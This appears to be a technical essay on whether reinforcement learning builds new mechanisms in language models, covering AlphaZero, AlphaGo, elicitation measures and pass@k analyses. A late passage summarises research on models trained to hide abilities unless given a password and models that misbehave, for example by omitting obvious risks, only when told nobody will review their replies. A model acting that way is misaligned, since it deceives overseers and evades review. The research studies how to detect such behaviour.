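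In one of the resulting examples, White's strongest pieces are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would take a pawn or piece with the rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep White's advantage.

Finally, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve positions like this one. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions and were tested again. Their scores depended on how often their moves matched AlphaZero's. All four scored higher after studying the examples.

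Schut and colleagues call this study preliminary, and chance could explain the result. If each grandmaster were as likely to do worse as better on the second test, all four would improve one time in sixteen. Schut and colleagues also describe no control group of grandmasters who studied other positions, so we can't tell whether the four learned particular concepts or just learned to distrust the obvious attacking move in puzzles chosen by AlphaZero.

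It is also unclear how new the concepts were. Schut and colleagues use "superhuman" for both knowledge that people lack and new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and they report that many of the concepts combine familiar chess ideas in unusual ways. That would help explain how experts could learn them from a few examples. The distinction matters for the dispute about language models because someone who holds the reuse view could accept that reinforcement learning finds new combinations of old parts and still deny that it builds new parts.

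AlphaZero also had to build the parts its concepts are made of, because it started with none. Its human-like concepts are therefore as good as its unfamiliar ones as evidence that reinforcement learning can build mechanisms. The work by Schut and colleagues adds some evidence that reinforcement learning can go beyond what people already know, which matters for language models because their pretraining text is mostly a record of what people know.

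### Starting from random weights or a base model

AlphaZero disproves the general claim that reinforcement learning can only select among mechanisms a network already has. But its network started with no useful mechanisms to strengthen, so the result doesn't show what the same kind of training would do to a base model that already has some. Suppose a model can check its arithmetic but rarely does. Strengthening whatever triggers the check would raise its reward quickly, while building a second checking mechanism would take more updates, and the early ones might bring no reward. Once the model answers reliably, a new mechanism could add little reward.

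A strong starting point can also make new mechanisms easier to build. In chess, even random legal moves lead to finished games, so AlphaZero could learn from the beginning. A language model with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a correct one-token answer about once in 100,000 attempts, and a correct page of reasoning essentially never. Pretraining provides the first successes for reinforcement learning to reinforce, along with partial skills that it might extend into something new. New mechanisms are therefore less necessary in a base model than in a random network, but reinforcement learning has better material to build them from. We can't tell from AlphaZero which effect is stronger.

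AlphaZero's training differs from RLVR in other ways. The table compares the AlphaZero run that McGrath and colleagues studied with AlphaGo's policy network, which suggests moves, and with DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

| | AlphaZero | AlphaGo's policy network | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Trained on human games | Trained on text |
| Search during reinforcement learning | Yes | No | No |
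| Learns from | Search results and game result | Game result | Checker's rewards |
| Updates | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,400 |

AlphaZero gets only one result per game, just as a language model gets one result per answer from a checker. But AlphaZero plays an opponent of equal strength, so it has a realistic chance of winning. In Go, where the usual scoring rules out draws, one of two equal players would win all sixteen games in a group only about once in 33,000 groups. A language model facing a very hard problem usually fails every attempt in a group, which gives GRPO no learning signal.

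The search gives AlphaZero far more information than the game's result alone. Training used up to 30 positions from each game, with a target probability for every legal move in each position. A chess position typically has about 35 legal moves, so one game could supply around a thousand target probabilities. By contrast, R1-Zero's checker produced one score for a whole chain of reasoning.

AlphaZero's network learns to imitate a search that plays better than the network alone. In this respect, AlphaZero is closer to distillation than to RLVR. Venhoff and colleagues argue that distillation adds new mechanisms, while reinforcement learning only changes when old ones operate. If they are right, AlphaZero's success might owe a lot to having a stronger teacher at every stage, which RLVR in its basic form lacks.

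The amount of training differed too. McGrath and colleagues ran a million updates on 4,096 positions each, or about four billion positions counting repeats. R1-Zero had about a hundredth as many updates and therefore far fewer opportunities to change, although the two kinds of update aren't equivalent, because a written answer can contain thousands of tokens. Failing to find a new mechanism after a short run is therefore weak evidence that a much longer run wouldn't produce one.

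### AlphaGo and move 37

AlphaGo's policy network is more like a post-trained language model, because it learned from people before it learned from self-play. Silver and colleagues first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 28 million positions from an online Go server. It chose the same move as the human in 57% of test positions. They then trained a copy further by having it play against earlier versions of itself.

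During this second stage, the network chose its moves without search. Training made all its moves in a game more probable if it won, including any mistakes, and less probable if it lost. GRPO treats the tokens of an answer the same way. The stage lasted one day and covered 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games. Silver and colleagues included no penalty for moving away from the human-trained network, so the rewards could change the copy without that constraint.

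The new network beat the human-trained one in more than 80% of games. Playing without search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. But the human-trained network was already strong. In a separate tournament, also playing without search, it won 55% of its games against Pachi on a more powerful setting.

We can't tell from these win rates whether self-play built anything new. A network that samples its moves will sometimes choose a bad one even when it gives a better one the highest probability. Self-play could raise the win rate a lot just by making the better moves more likely, without adding any new understanding of Go. A match between the self-play network and a human-trained network that always played its most probable move would have been a useful control. Silver and colleagues don't report one, and they didn't compare the two networks'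 internal representations either.

One of the AlphaGo team's findings does fit the reuse view. With search added, AlphaGo played better using move suggestions from the network trained on human games than from the self-play network, even though the self-play network was stronger without search. The team presumes this is because people consider a varied range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

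Self-play did improve AlphaGo's judgement of positions. Silver and colleagues trained a value network to predict the winners of games between copies of the self-play network. In the full program, this value network worked better than one based on the player trained on human games. AlphaGo therefore evaluated moves by combining human-like suggestions with evaluations that partly came from reinforcement learning.

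This combination makes move 37 hard to interpret. AlphaGo played it in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Envisioning's *Move 37* reports that commentators first took it for a mistake, and that the policy network gave it a probability of about one in ten thousand. That figure is widely repeated, but it can't be checked against the paper by Silver and colleagues, which came out before the match. If AlphaGo still used the human-trained network to suggest moves, as in the paper, the figure is an estimate of how likely a strong human player would be to choose the move.

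Taken at face value, a probability of one in ten thousand is much lower than chance. About 325 of the 361 points on the Go board would still have been empty, so a player choosing at random would have picked the move about thirty times as often. The network gives some probability to every legal move, including terrible ones, so giving some to this move doesn't show that it already had a mechanism for recognising the move as good. Similarly, an occasional correct answer from a base model doesn't show that the model already had a mechanism for recognising that answer as correct.

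The search could still have found the move. If it looked as good as a rival move with a starting probability of 50%, the formula above would make the search try it after about 5,000 visits to the rival. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must then have received a very high value to overcome its low starting probability. In the version Silver and colleagues describe, half of that value came from the value network and half from quick simulated games played by a simpler human-trained model. The whole program could therefore find a strong move that its human-trained part considered very unlikely. But looking far enough ahead might have been enough to find it, so Move 37 doesn't show that reinforcement learning gave a network a new concept.

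### The equivalent finding in a language model

Researchers would need checkpoints from before and throughout reinforcement learning to get a result like that of McGrath and colleagues in a language model. They would have to identify a computation that the final model uses, show that the base model lacked it, and follow its appearance during training. Showing that it was missing at the start was easy for AlphaZero, which began as a random network. A base model already represents so much that a probe may find signs of almost any concept, and a probe that finds nothing may have missed it. Researchers would also need to disable the computation in the final model and show that the new ability disappears, because they couldn't assume that reinforcement learning had built everything, as they could with AlphaZero.

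The method of Schut and colleagues would be harder to adapt to language models. They ran both human games and AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's own network, so their test measured whether a concept was new relative to human play. A language-model version would have to compare the base and post-trained networks, and rule out that the base model has the same concept but rarely uses it. A teachability test would also be ambiguous. If a base model learned the supposedly new concept from a few examples, the examples might have been good, or the model might already have had most of what it needed. The same ambiguity would arise if language models fine-tuned on chess puzzles learned quickly.

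The clearest equivalent would be a language model that learns, through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, to solve problems with a method absent from its pretraining text. Its base model would lack the method's central computation, and removing that computation from the trained model would make the method fail. This would show that reinforcement learning had built a new mechanism, even if that mechanism used older computations such as arithmetic or memory for earlier steps. AlphaZero makes such a result plausible, but demonstrating it requires experiments on language models.

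## What would have to be observed to reject the reuse view

An experiment like that could count against the reuse view only if both sides agreed on what "new" means, and at present they use the word differently. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) uses it both ways about one result. The paper describes reinforcement learning that exposes a model to another model's wrong drafts, and it presents the result as a challenge to the idea that such training only sharpens what the base model already does. It then explains the result as bringing out abilities that were "already present but dormant". Both descriptions could be accurate, since a trained model might reach answers the base model practically never reaches while relying entirely on mechanisms the base model already had.

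In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, accept that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens the base model when answers are short, the problems are narrow and the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. They call it discovery when a model learns to chain skills it already has, such as attempting a solution, checking it and revising it, into longer sequences than the base model would normally produce. Someone who holds the reuse view could accept all of this and describe the chaining as reuse of existing skills.

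### Five degrees of change

Suppose a base model can add and multiply, and reinforcement learning sharply improves its accuracy on nested expressions such as 2 * (3 * (4 + 5) + 1). At least five different changes could explain the improvement.

The smallest is a change in timing. The base model can work from the innermost bracket outwards, but it usually works from left to right, so it answers 17 to 3 * (4 + 5). After training, the addition runs first and the answer is 27. The two operations haven't changed, only what triggers them. (The trigger may itself be a computation that training built, which was the difficulty with the hybrid models of Venhoff and colleagues.)

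Training could also make the operations more reliable. If the base model gets each operation right 80% of the time, it gets all four operations in the longer expression right about 41% of the time. Raising accuracy on each operation to 99% would raise accuracy on the whole expression to about 96%.

A third possibility is that the trained model chains operations in its written reasoning. The base model does one operation and stops, whereas the trained model writes 4 + 5 = 9, then 3 * 9 = 27, then 27 + 1 = 28, then 2 * 28 = 56. Each line needs only an operation the base model could already perform, and the trained model can read the previous result from the text. The discovery Setlur and Kumar describe is a change of this kind.

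Training could then compress the chain, so that the model answers 27 to 3 * (4 + 5) without writing the 9. Abdulsalam and colleagues observed a visible version of this in an artificial grammar, where reinforcement learning produced single rewrites that replaced several steps. Compression inside a network may require substantial changes, because a network computes layer by layer and the multiplication can use the 9 only if the addition finishes in an earlier layer. If the base model's addition finishes too late, training has to build an earlier adder, a later multiplier or a direct route from the three numbers to 27. Even if the addition and multiplication don't change, the link between them may be new.

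The largest change would be a feature or component with no counterpart in the base model. For example, the trained model might represent how many brackets enclose each number and use this to determine which operation runs first, while nothing in the base model did so. Real base models are trained on a lot of code and probably track brackets already, so this example would be hard to find in practice.

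Finding a component in the post-trained model that the base model lacks would refute the reuse view. Changes in when existing mechanisms activate, or how reliably, would not refute it, because the view predicts them. The view is also consistent with post-training chaining mechanisms together, provided that old mechanisms perform each step and choose the next one.

Whether compression creates a new mechanism is disputed. If a mechanism has to carry out the whole computation, a base model with an adder and a multiplier but no link between them has no mechanism for doing nested sums internally, and training that adds the link creates one. A defender of reuse could still claim that post-training builds no new features. That claim is reasonable but weaker, because researchers could no longer use a complete list of the base model's features to determine what the trained model can compute.

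### Definitions that leave nothing to test

Some versions of the reuse view are compatible with any observation. If every recombination of existing parts counts as reuse, then AlphaZero only reused its random starting network, because the trained network has the same artificial neurons with different connection strengths. Claims about outputs have a similar problem. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that language models give non-zero probability to a great many token sequences, so a non-zero probability alone, like that of AlphaGo's move 37, is no evidence of a mechanism.

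The construction view becomes just as empty if every change to the weights counts as a new mechanism, because a single training step would then prove it right. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, raised a model's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers, which occupy 26 bytes. It would be strange to say that those numbers must contain a new mechanism for mathematics just because the weights changed.

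Li and Liu propose a definition between these extremes. They define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can practically produce given limited sampling, search and training. Post-training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour within that support more likely, and creates one if it changes the support.

Their mathematics shows why a dramatic improvement can still be elicitation. Suppose reinforcement learning maximises reward *R* minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model's probabilities $p_0$. For two possible answers *a* and *b*, the ideal solution *q* satisfies

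$$\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Let *a* be a correct answer with reward 1, and let *b* be a wrong answer with reward 0 that the base model gives a thousand times as often. With β at 0.2, the correct answer would still appear only about 13% of the time if these were the only two options. With β at 0.1, it would appear about 96% of the time. The base model's behaviour looks transformed, but the formula has only reweighted two answers it could already give. (Real training may stop well short of this ideal solution.)

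Li and Liu expect post-training to create new mechanisms when success lies behind a barrier, a series of intermediate steps too unlikely for ordinary sampling to complete. They think reinforcement learning can cross such barriers when developers combine it with something that changes how the model generates attempts, such as search, tools or rewards for useful intermediate steps.

Their definition is an improvement because it can classify a behaviour as either within reach or out of reach, but the result depends on the sampling budget. A behaviour that occurs once in a million samples is out of reach with a thousand attempts but within reach with ten million. The definition also concerns behaviour, so it can't settle what happened inside the model. A model that replaces a slow method with a compressed one might have a new mechanism and still give exactly the same final answers.

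### How much information training supplies

Another approach is to measure how much information it takes to bring out an ability. A small hint should be enough if the base model already has the ability; otherwise, training has to supply the missing information.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a quantity called excess description length (EDL). Before each training example, they measure how many bits it would take to encode the correct answer using the model's current predictions. An answer with probability ½ takes one bit, and less likely answers take more. They then subtract the average number of bits the final model needs on new examples, and add up the differences:

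$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ just before the model trains on that pair, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on unseen questions.

Two hypothetical models both start at 6.5 bits per answer on nested sums, or about a 1% probability of the right answer, and finish at 0.5 bits, or about 71%. The first improves fully after three examples, so it has absorbed 18 bits. The second improves gradually over 2,000 examples, averaging 3 bits above its final level, so it has absorbed 6,000. Their scores are identical before and after training, but the difference in bits absorbed suggests that training elicited an existing ability in the first model and taught the second a new one.

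Donoway and colleagues also predict that elicitation and teaching will show different patterns as the training set grows. In elicitation, the information absorbed per example falls steadily, because the first few examples provide most of what the model needs. In teaching, it can rise at first, because a model may need to see several parts of a skill before any of them helps much. They recommend scoring only the answer itself, because learning the answer format can disturb both patterns.

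Related experiments provide two useful checks on EDL. Shuffling the answers, so that there was nothing general to learn, reduced EDL almost to zero. Teaching a model multiplication beforehand made a later task look like elicitation rather than teaching, and reduced the information it required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is good evidence that EDL responds to what a model already has. *Bits That Count*, which applies EDL to several model families and kinds of task, also finds that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching, and sometimes only one example.

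A related approach is to count how many parameters have to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters.

Morris and colleagues point out that *k* right-or-wrong rewards in reinforcement learning carry at most *k* bits. They trained on GSM8K's 7,500 problems three times, with four answers per problem each time, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. They trained 13 numbers, which set the strengths of fixed random patterns that altered each weight matrix along its own dominant directions. With 13 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 91% and supervised fine-tuning reached 83%.

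This result fits the reuse view well, but the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already received post-training. Morris and colleagues also suggest that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Training 196 parameters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recovered 87% of the average gain from full training across six mathematics benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-7B-Math, which lacks that instruction tuning, 196 parameters recovered only about 29% of the gain, and about 100,000 recovered 80%. The rest of the gain might come from something new or from many small adjustments to old mechanisms.

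Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, apply a similar idea to any method of adapting a model. The hypothesis in their title holds that models learn nearly all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. They argue that its supporters and critics have been measuring different things because nobody had defined those terms precisely. Their alternative is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. The information a model $\theta$ contains about task *T* at score δ is then

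$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

where the first term is the shortest program's length without the model and the second is its length with access to the model's weights. The program can contain prompts, training examples or weight changes, so the measure puts all three on one scale.

On some tasks, programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. But getting the best performance from a pretrained model could take megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training reduced this by several orders of magnitude. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be for the adaptation to count as superficial, because they see no principled cut-off. No one can compute the shortest length exactly either, so failing to find a short program may only mean that the researchers missed it. Finding one does show that little information was needed,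 which makes the measure better at supporting reuse than at refuting it.

Even an exact number of bits wouldn't identify a mechanism. Donoway and colleagues say that EDL doesn't show how a model improved, and their analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning. A model may gain a large amount of information just by learning facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to match medical terms with their identifier codes. The best predictor of how quickly it learned a pair was whether the pretrained model already had some hidden knowledge of it. Unfamiliar codes take longer to learn, but memorising more of them doesn't require a new kind of computation.

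A small amount of information can also produce many new mechanisms. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and AlphaZero developed its chess concepts from them through self-play. This took a great deal of computation, which a count of bits doesn't measure.

### What each view predicts

The predictions below assume that the reuse view covers mechanisms as well as features, so a necessary new internal link would count against it.

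| Candidate observation | Reuse view predicts | Construction view predicts | Rival explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model solves problems the base model failed in many samples | Better prompts, steering or more samples bring out the same method | The base model still lacks the method | The base model's success rate was low but not zero |
| The ability is costly to teach | A small hint is enough once researchers find the right one | Complex new skills need substantial information or computation | Training supplied facts or a new answer format |
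| The trained model does in one internal step what the base model had to write out | The base model already has the internal link, perhaps weakly | Training created the link | The model memorised the answers |
| A trained feature has no match in the base model's dictionary | A better search finds a match | The feature's function is missing too | The dictionary missed the feature, or its direction moved |
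| Ablating the candidate mechanism removes the ability | The base model has an equivalent mechanism | The base model has no equivalent | The ablation damaged the model generally |

Several of these observations would be unsurprising under either view. For example, even if a new ability depends on a particular circuit, pretraining could have built that circuit. Rejecting the reuse view requires a combination of results on the same behaviour in the same model.

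### What a refutation needs

Researchers would first have to name the behaviour, decide whether a compressed chain counts as new, and set how many samples and how much steering the base model will get. Otherwise, a defender of the reuse view could always ask for more samples, and a critic could stop sampling as soon as the base model had failed often enough to support their case.

The range of test problems must also be specified. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) calls a pretrained capability strongly relevant if using it gives the correct output across the whole fine-tuning task, and weakly relevant otherwise. Working from left to right and ignoring brackets gives the correct answer to (4 + 5) * 3 but the wrong one to 3 * (4 + 5). A base model that did this could seem to understand brackets if the test contained only expressions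 of the first kind.

The next requirement is a serious attempt to elicit the behaviour from the base model by prompting, sampling and steering. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on models deliberately trained to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password. According to a forum summary of the paper, fine-tuning was the best way to elicit the abilities without the password, prompting with examples and supplying the start of the answer worked moderately well, and steering was ineffective. Failing to elicit a behaviour by steering is therefore weak evidence that it is absent.

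Fine-tuning is itself post-training, so it might teach the ability instead of revealing it. One solution is to restrict how much it can teach. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to behave badly only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their replies. One, for example, omitted obvious risks. The researchers couldn't distinguish these models from matched controls in ten attempts to expose the behaviour through prompts and the openings of replies. But when they fine-tuned only 5% of the parameters on open examples of each behaviour, the models that already had it generally learned to show it sooner than the controls did. This difference disappeared when they trained too many parameters, and the models learned nothing if they trained too few.

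The method would need more testing before anyone used it to show that a mechanism was absent. Kane and colleagues studied differences in how readily models do something they are all capable of. In one comparison, even the model with a hidden habit of leaving tasks unfinished struggled to learn that habit from examples, so learning can be slow even when the behaviour is already there.

If elicitation fails, ablation has to show that the trained model's ability depends on the candidate mechanism. In the running example, disabling the proposed bracket mechanism should make the model fail on nested expressions but leave simple addition and multiplication intact. Disabling other components of similar size should do much less damage. If the model still solves nested expressions, the mechanism may be unnecessary, or another part of the network may have taken over its function.

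Researchers would then have to try to rebuild the mechanism from base-model features and fail. They need to limit the number of features in advance, because a rebuild with enough features will always succeed. If each activation consists of 4,096 numbers, any 4,096 independent directions can be combined to reproduce any other exactly. A better test would replace the candidate with a combination of a few base-model features and check whether the trained model still solves the problems. Researchers should also look for the computation itself in the base model, which might contain every feature involved but lack the link between them.

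Finally, the method has to detect a new mechanism where researchers know one exists. They could pretrain a small model on data without multiplication, teach it to multiply and check whether the method identifies what was added. Retraining an ordinary language model as a diffusion model, which fills in masked text, may provide a larger known case. Researchers could also test for false positives using a model with a password-protected ability, since unlocking that ability shouldn't register as building it. If a method finds only one in ten planted mechanisms, its failure to find a new mechanism elsewhere is almost no evidence that none exists. Some of the planted mechanisms should be hard to interpret, because Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be the easiest to find.

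## Problems the base model never solves, however often it is sampled

The easiest of these observations to collect is a problem that the trained model solves and the base model never does, because researchers only have to sample answers from both models and run an automatic checker. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should produce those solutions too, given enough attempts. This comparison is the most widely used behavioural test of the reuse view.

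### From samples to pass@k

If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is about 92%. A large *k* therefore reveals solutions that a single attempt would almost always miss.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers draw *n* samples, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the *c* correct ones. Substituting *c*/*n* for *p* gives an estimate that is too low on average. The usual estimator avoids this by working out what fraction of the possible groups of *k* samples contain no correct answer:

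$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. The first formula with *p* = 1/4 would give about 44%. Researchers then average the estimates over all the problems in a benchmark.

When *k* equals *n*, the only possible group is the full set of samples, so a problem counts as solved if even one answer in a thousand is correct, and as unsolved otherwise. Most of the dispute is about results at this end of the curve.

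### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to mathematics, programming and problems that include images. For mathematics, they mainly compared Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to versions trained by GRPO. The benchmarks ranged from GSM8K's word problems to the 2024 AIME. They usually drew 128 samples per problem on the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on the small competition sets. The base and trained models received the same prompt, without worked examples.

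The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems that includes a lot of physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. A distilled model stayed above its base model at every *k*, which fits the difference Venhoff and colleagues found between distillation and reinforcement learning.

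Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds what current RLVR can achieve, but some of their own results are exceptions. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different reinforcement learning algorithms, all six models scored slightly above the base model on MATH-500 at *k* = 256, at 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. In one range of about fifty programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, though it missed four that the starting model had solved. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they mean the base model doesn't always overtake the trained model at large *k*.

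The crossing is also weaker evidence against new mechanisms than it looks. Pass@k at large *k* measures how many problems a model can solve. Training could build a mechanism that helps with some problems but also make the model's attempts less varied on others, so the total could fall despite the new mechanism.

To look at the reasoning itself, Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. They took 16 of the trained model's answers to each of two AIME problems. Under the base model, these answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more typical answers. But perplexity averages over every token, so a thousand-token answer could have low perplexity even if it contained a few choices that the base model would almost never make.

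### The support argument

A model's support is the set of outputs it gives a probability above zero. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so training can't enlarge its support. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore ask, much as Li and Liu do, whether a solution is likely enough to appear in a realistic number of samples.

In the formula Li and Liu use for idealised training, all correct answers to a problem earn the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. An answer that was a million times rarer than another correct answer remains a million times rarer. Wu and colleagues prove that this idealised process never lowers pass@k for any *k*. So when real training loses solutions, the cause must be something the idealised version leaves out, such as learning from a limited sample of answers or sharing weights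 between problems.

In practice, models can lose solutions during training. Wu and colleagues compared models problem by problem, counting a problem as gained if only the trained model solved it and lost if only the starting model did. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a reinforcement learning recipe, and drew 256 samples per problem. On 675 olympiad problems, the model gained 25 and lost 61. Supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset gained 49 and lost 25. Every model they tested that was trained with reinforcement learning lost more problems than it gained overall. They drew at most 8,192 samples per mathematics problem.

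But most of those comparisons began with a distilled model, so they don't show what reinforcement learning does to a base model. Some also left little room for gains. Skywork-OR1-7B gained only 2 mathematics problems and lost 34, but its starting model had already solved 1,440 of the 1,547, which left only 107 to gain.

Chance also moves problems between the categories. If the base model and the trained model each solve a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, each has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 samples. About 23% of the time, only the trained model will solve it, which looks like a gain from training. Just as often, only the base model will solve it, which looks like a loss. Researchers who find a problem that only the trained model solves should therefore sample both models on it again before drawing conclusions.

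### What no success in 1,024 samples rules out

If a model fails *n* times in a row, the highest success rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a base model fails a problem in all 1,024 samples, its true success rate on that problem could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. After 8,192 failures, the upper limit is about 0.04%. Ruling out a success rate above one in a million would take about three million samples of a single problem, all of them failures.

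Rates in this range do occur. Wu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B a set of dice problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. The model solved none of them within 4 attempts and 48% within 1,024. Within 8,192 attempts it solved them all. Researchers who stopped at 1,024 would have put half of these problems beyond its reach. (ProRL, a model that Nvidia produced from it by long reinforcement learning, needed only 32 attempts.)

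A model can also fail because of how it formats its answers. Wu and colleagues found that the starting model often gave Reasoning Gym answers in a format the checker didn't expect, such as a palindrome with spaces between the letters. ProRL had trained on these puzzles and generally used the expected format, so Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and made the checker more tolerant before comparing the two. Without such corrections, a model that has learned only to format its answers could appear to have learned to solve the puzzles.

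Long problems cause a more basic difficulty, because a model that can usually do each step may still almost never complete them all. Suppose a solution takes fifty steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the solution in 0.8^50 of its attempts, or about 1.4 in 100,000. The chance of even one success in 1,024 samples is about 1.5%, and researchers would need roughly 210,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 98%, the model succeeds in 36% of single attempts, even though it has not learned any new step.

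Reinforcement learning could improve the steps on shorter problems, since the same model would solve five-step problems about 33% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest something similar for the few puzzles where training added solutions. Colouring a graph, for example, requires many local choices that must fit together, and training may have made the model better at combining operations that were already partly reliable.

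The reuse view allows this change in reliability, but the calculation doesn't show that it happened in any real model. A model might go from 80% to 98% because old operations became more dependable or because training built a new mechanism that catches errors, and the success rates would be the same in both cases.

### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

A base model can also pass the test by guessing, without being able to solve the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being correct, and 1,024 guesses have about a 64% chance of including at least one correct answer. With 1,024 guesses per problem, random guessing would get about nineteen problems right on average on a thirty-problem paper.

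| How the answer is produced | Success per attempt | Pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty steps, each 80% reliable | 0.0014% | 1.5% |
| Random guess among 1,000 answers | 0.1% | 64% |
| Fifty steps, each 98% reliable | 36% | Almost 100% |

At *k* = 1,024, random guessing scores far above a model that knows every step of the method but makes too many mistakes.

A base model spreads its answers more widely than a post-trained one, which gives it more chances to hit the right answer by luck. Wu and colleagues measured this spread on the 2024 AIME using entropy, which is higher when answers are more varied. Their average entropies are equivalent to about eleven equally common answers for Qwen2.5-32B and about three for DAPO-32B, the model trained from it. So some of the base model's advantage at large *k* could come from variety alone.

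Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that lucky answers explain much of the crossing. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (CoT, the model's written reasoning) are correct. In the estimator above, *c* becomes the number of samples that meet both conditions.

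They also explain how a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of samples with correct reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that incorrect reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group of samples, GRPO's average advantage for correct reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

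This is positive whenever α is greater than β. For example, suppose 20% of samples contain correct reasoning, and 90% of those and 10% of the rest reach the right answer. Correct reasoning then has an average advantage of about +1.46, and incorrect reasoning about −0.36. Training therefore favours correct reasoning on average, even though the checker checks only the answers.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, using another language model to judge the reasoning. They ran the judge several times on each solution and reported results for requiring at least one favourable verdict, a majority, or all of them. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to *K* = 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the competition took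 place after the base model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. The advantage was slight on MATH-500 and the AMC 2023 competition problems, and absent on Minerva.

These results are a good reason not to accept the crossing curves at face value, at least for problems with short numerical answers. They count less against the reuse view itself, because the formula describes how training strengthens correct reasoning that already appears in the model's samples, and if $p_c$ is zero there is nothing to strengthen. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 AIME rose noticeably within the first 20 training steps. This quick improvement seems easier to explain if the model already had most of what it needed.

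The judge may also favour the trained model. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that did a step internally but didn't write it out could lose credit for a sound solution. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, DAPO-32B wrote about 5,000 tokens per answer and its base model about 1,400.

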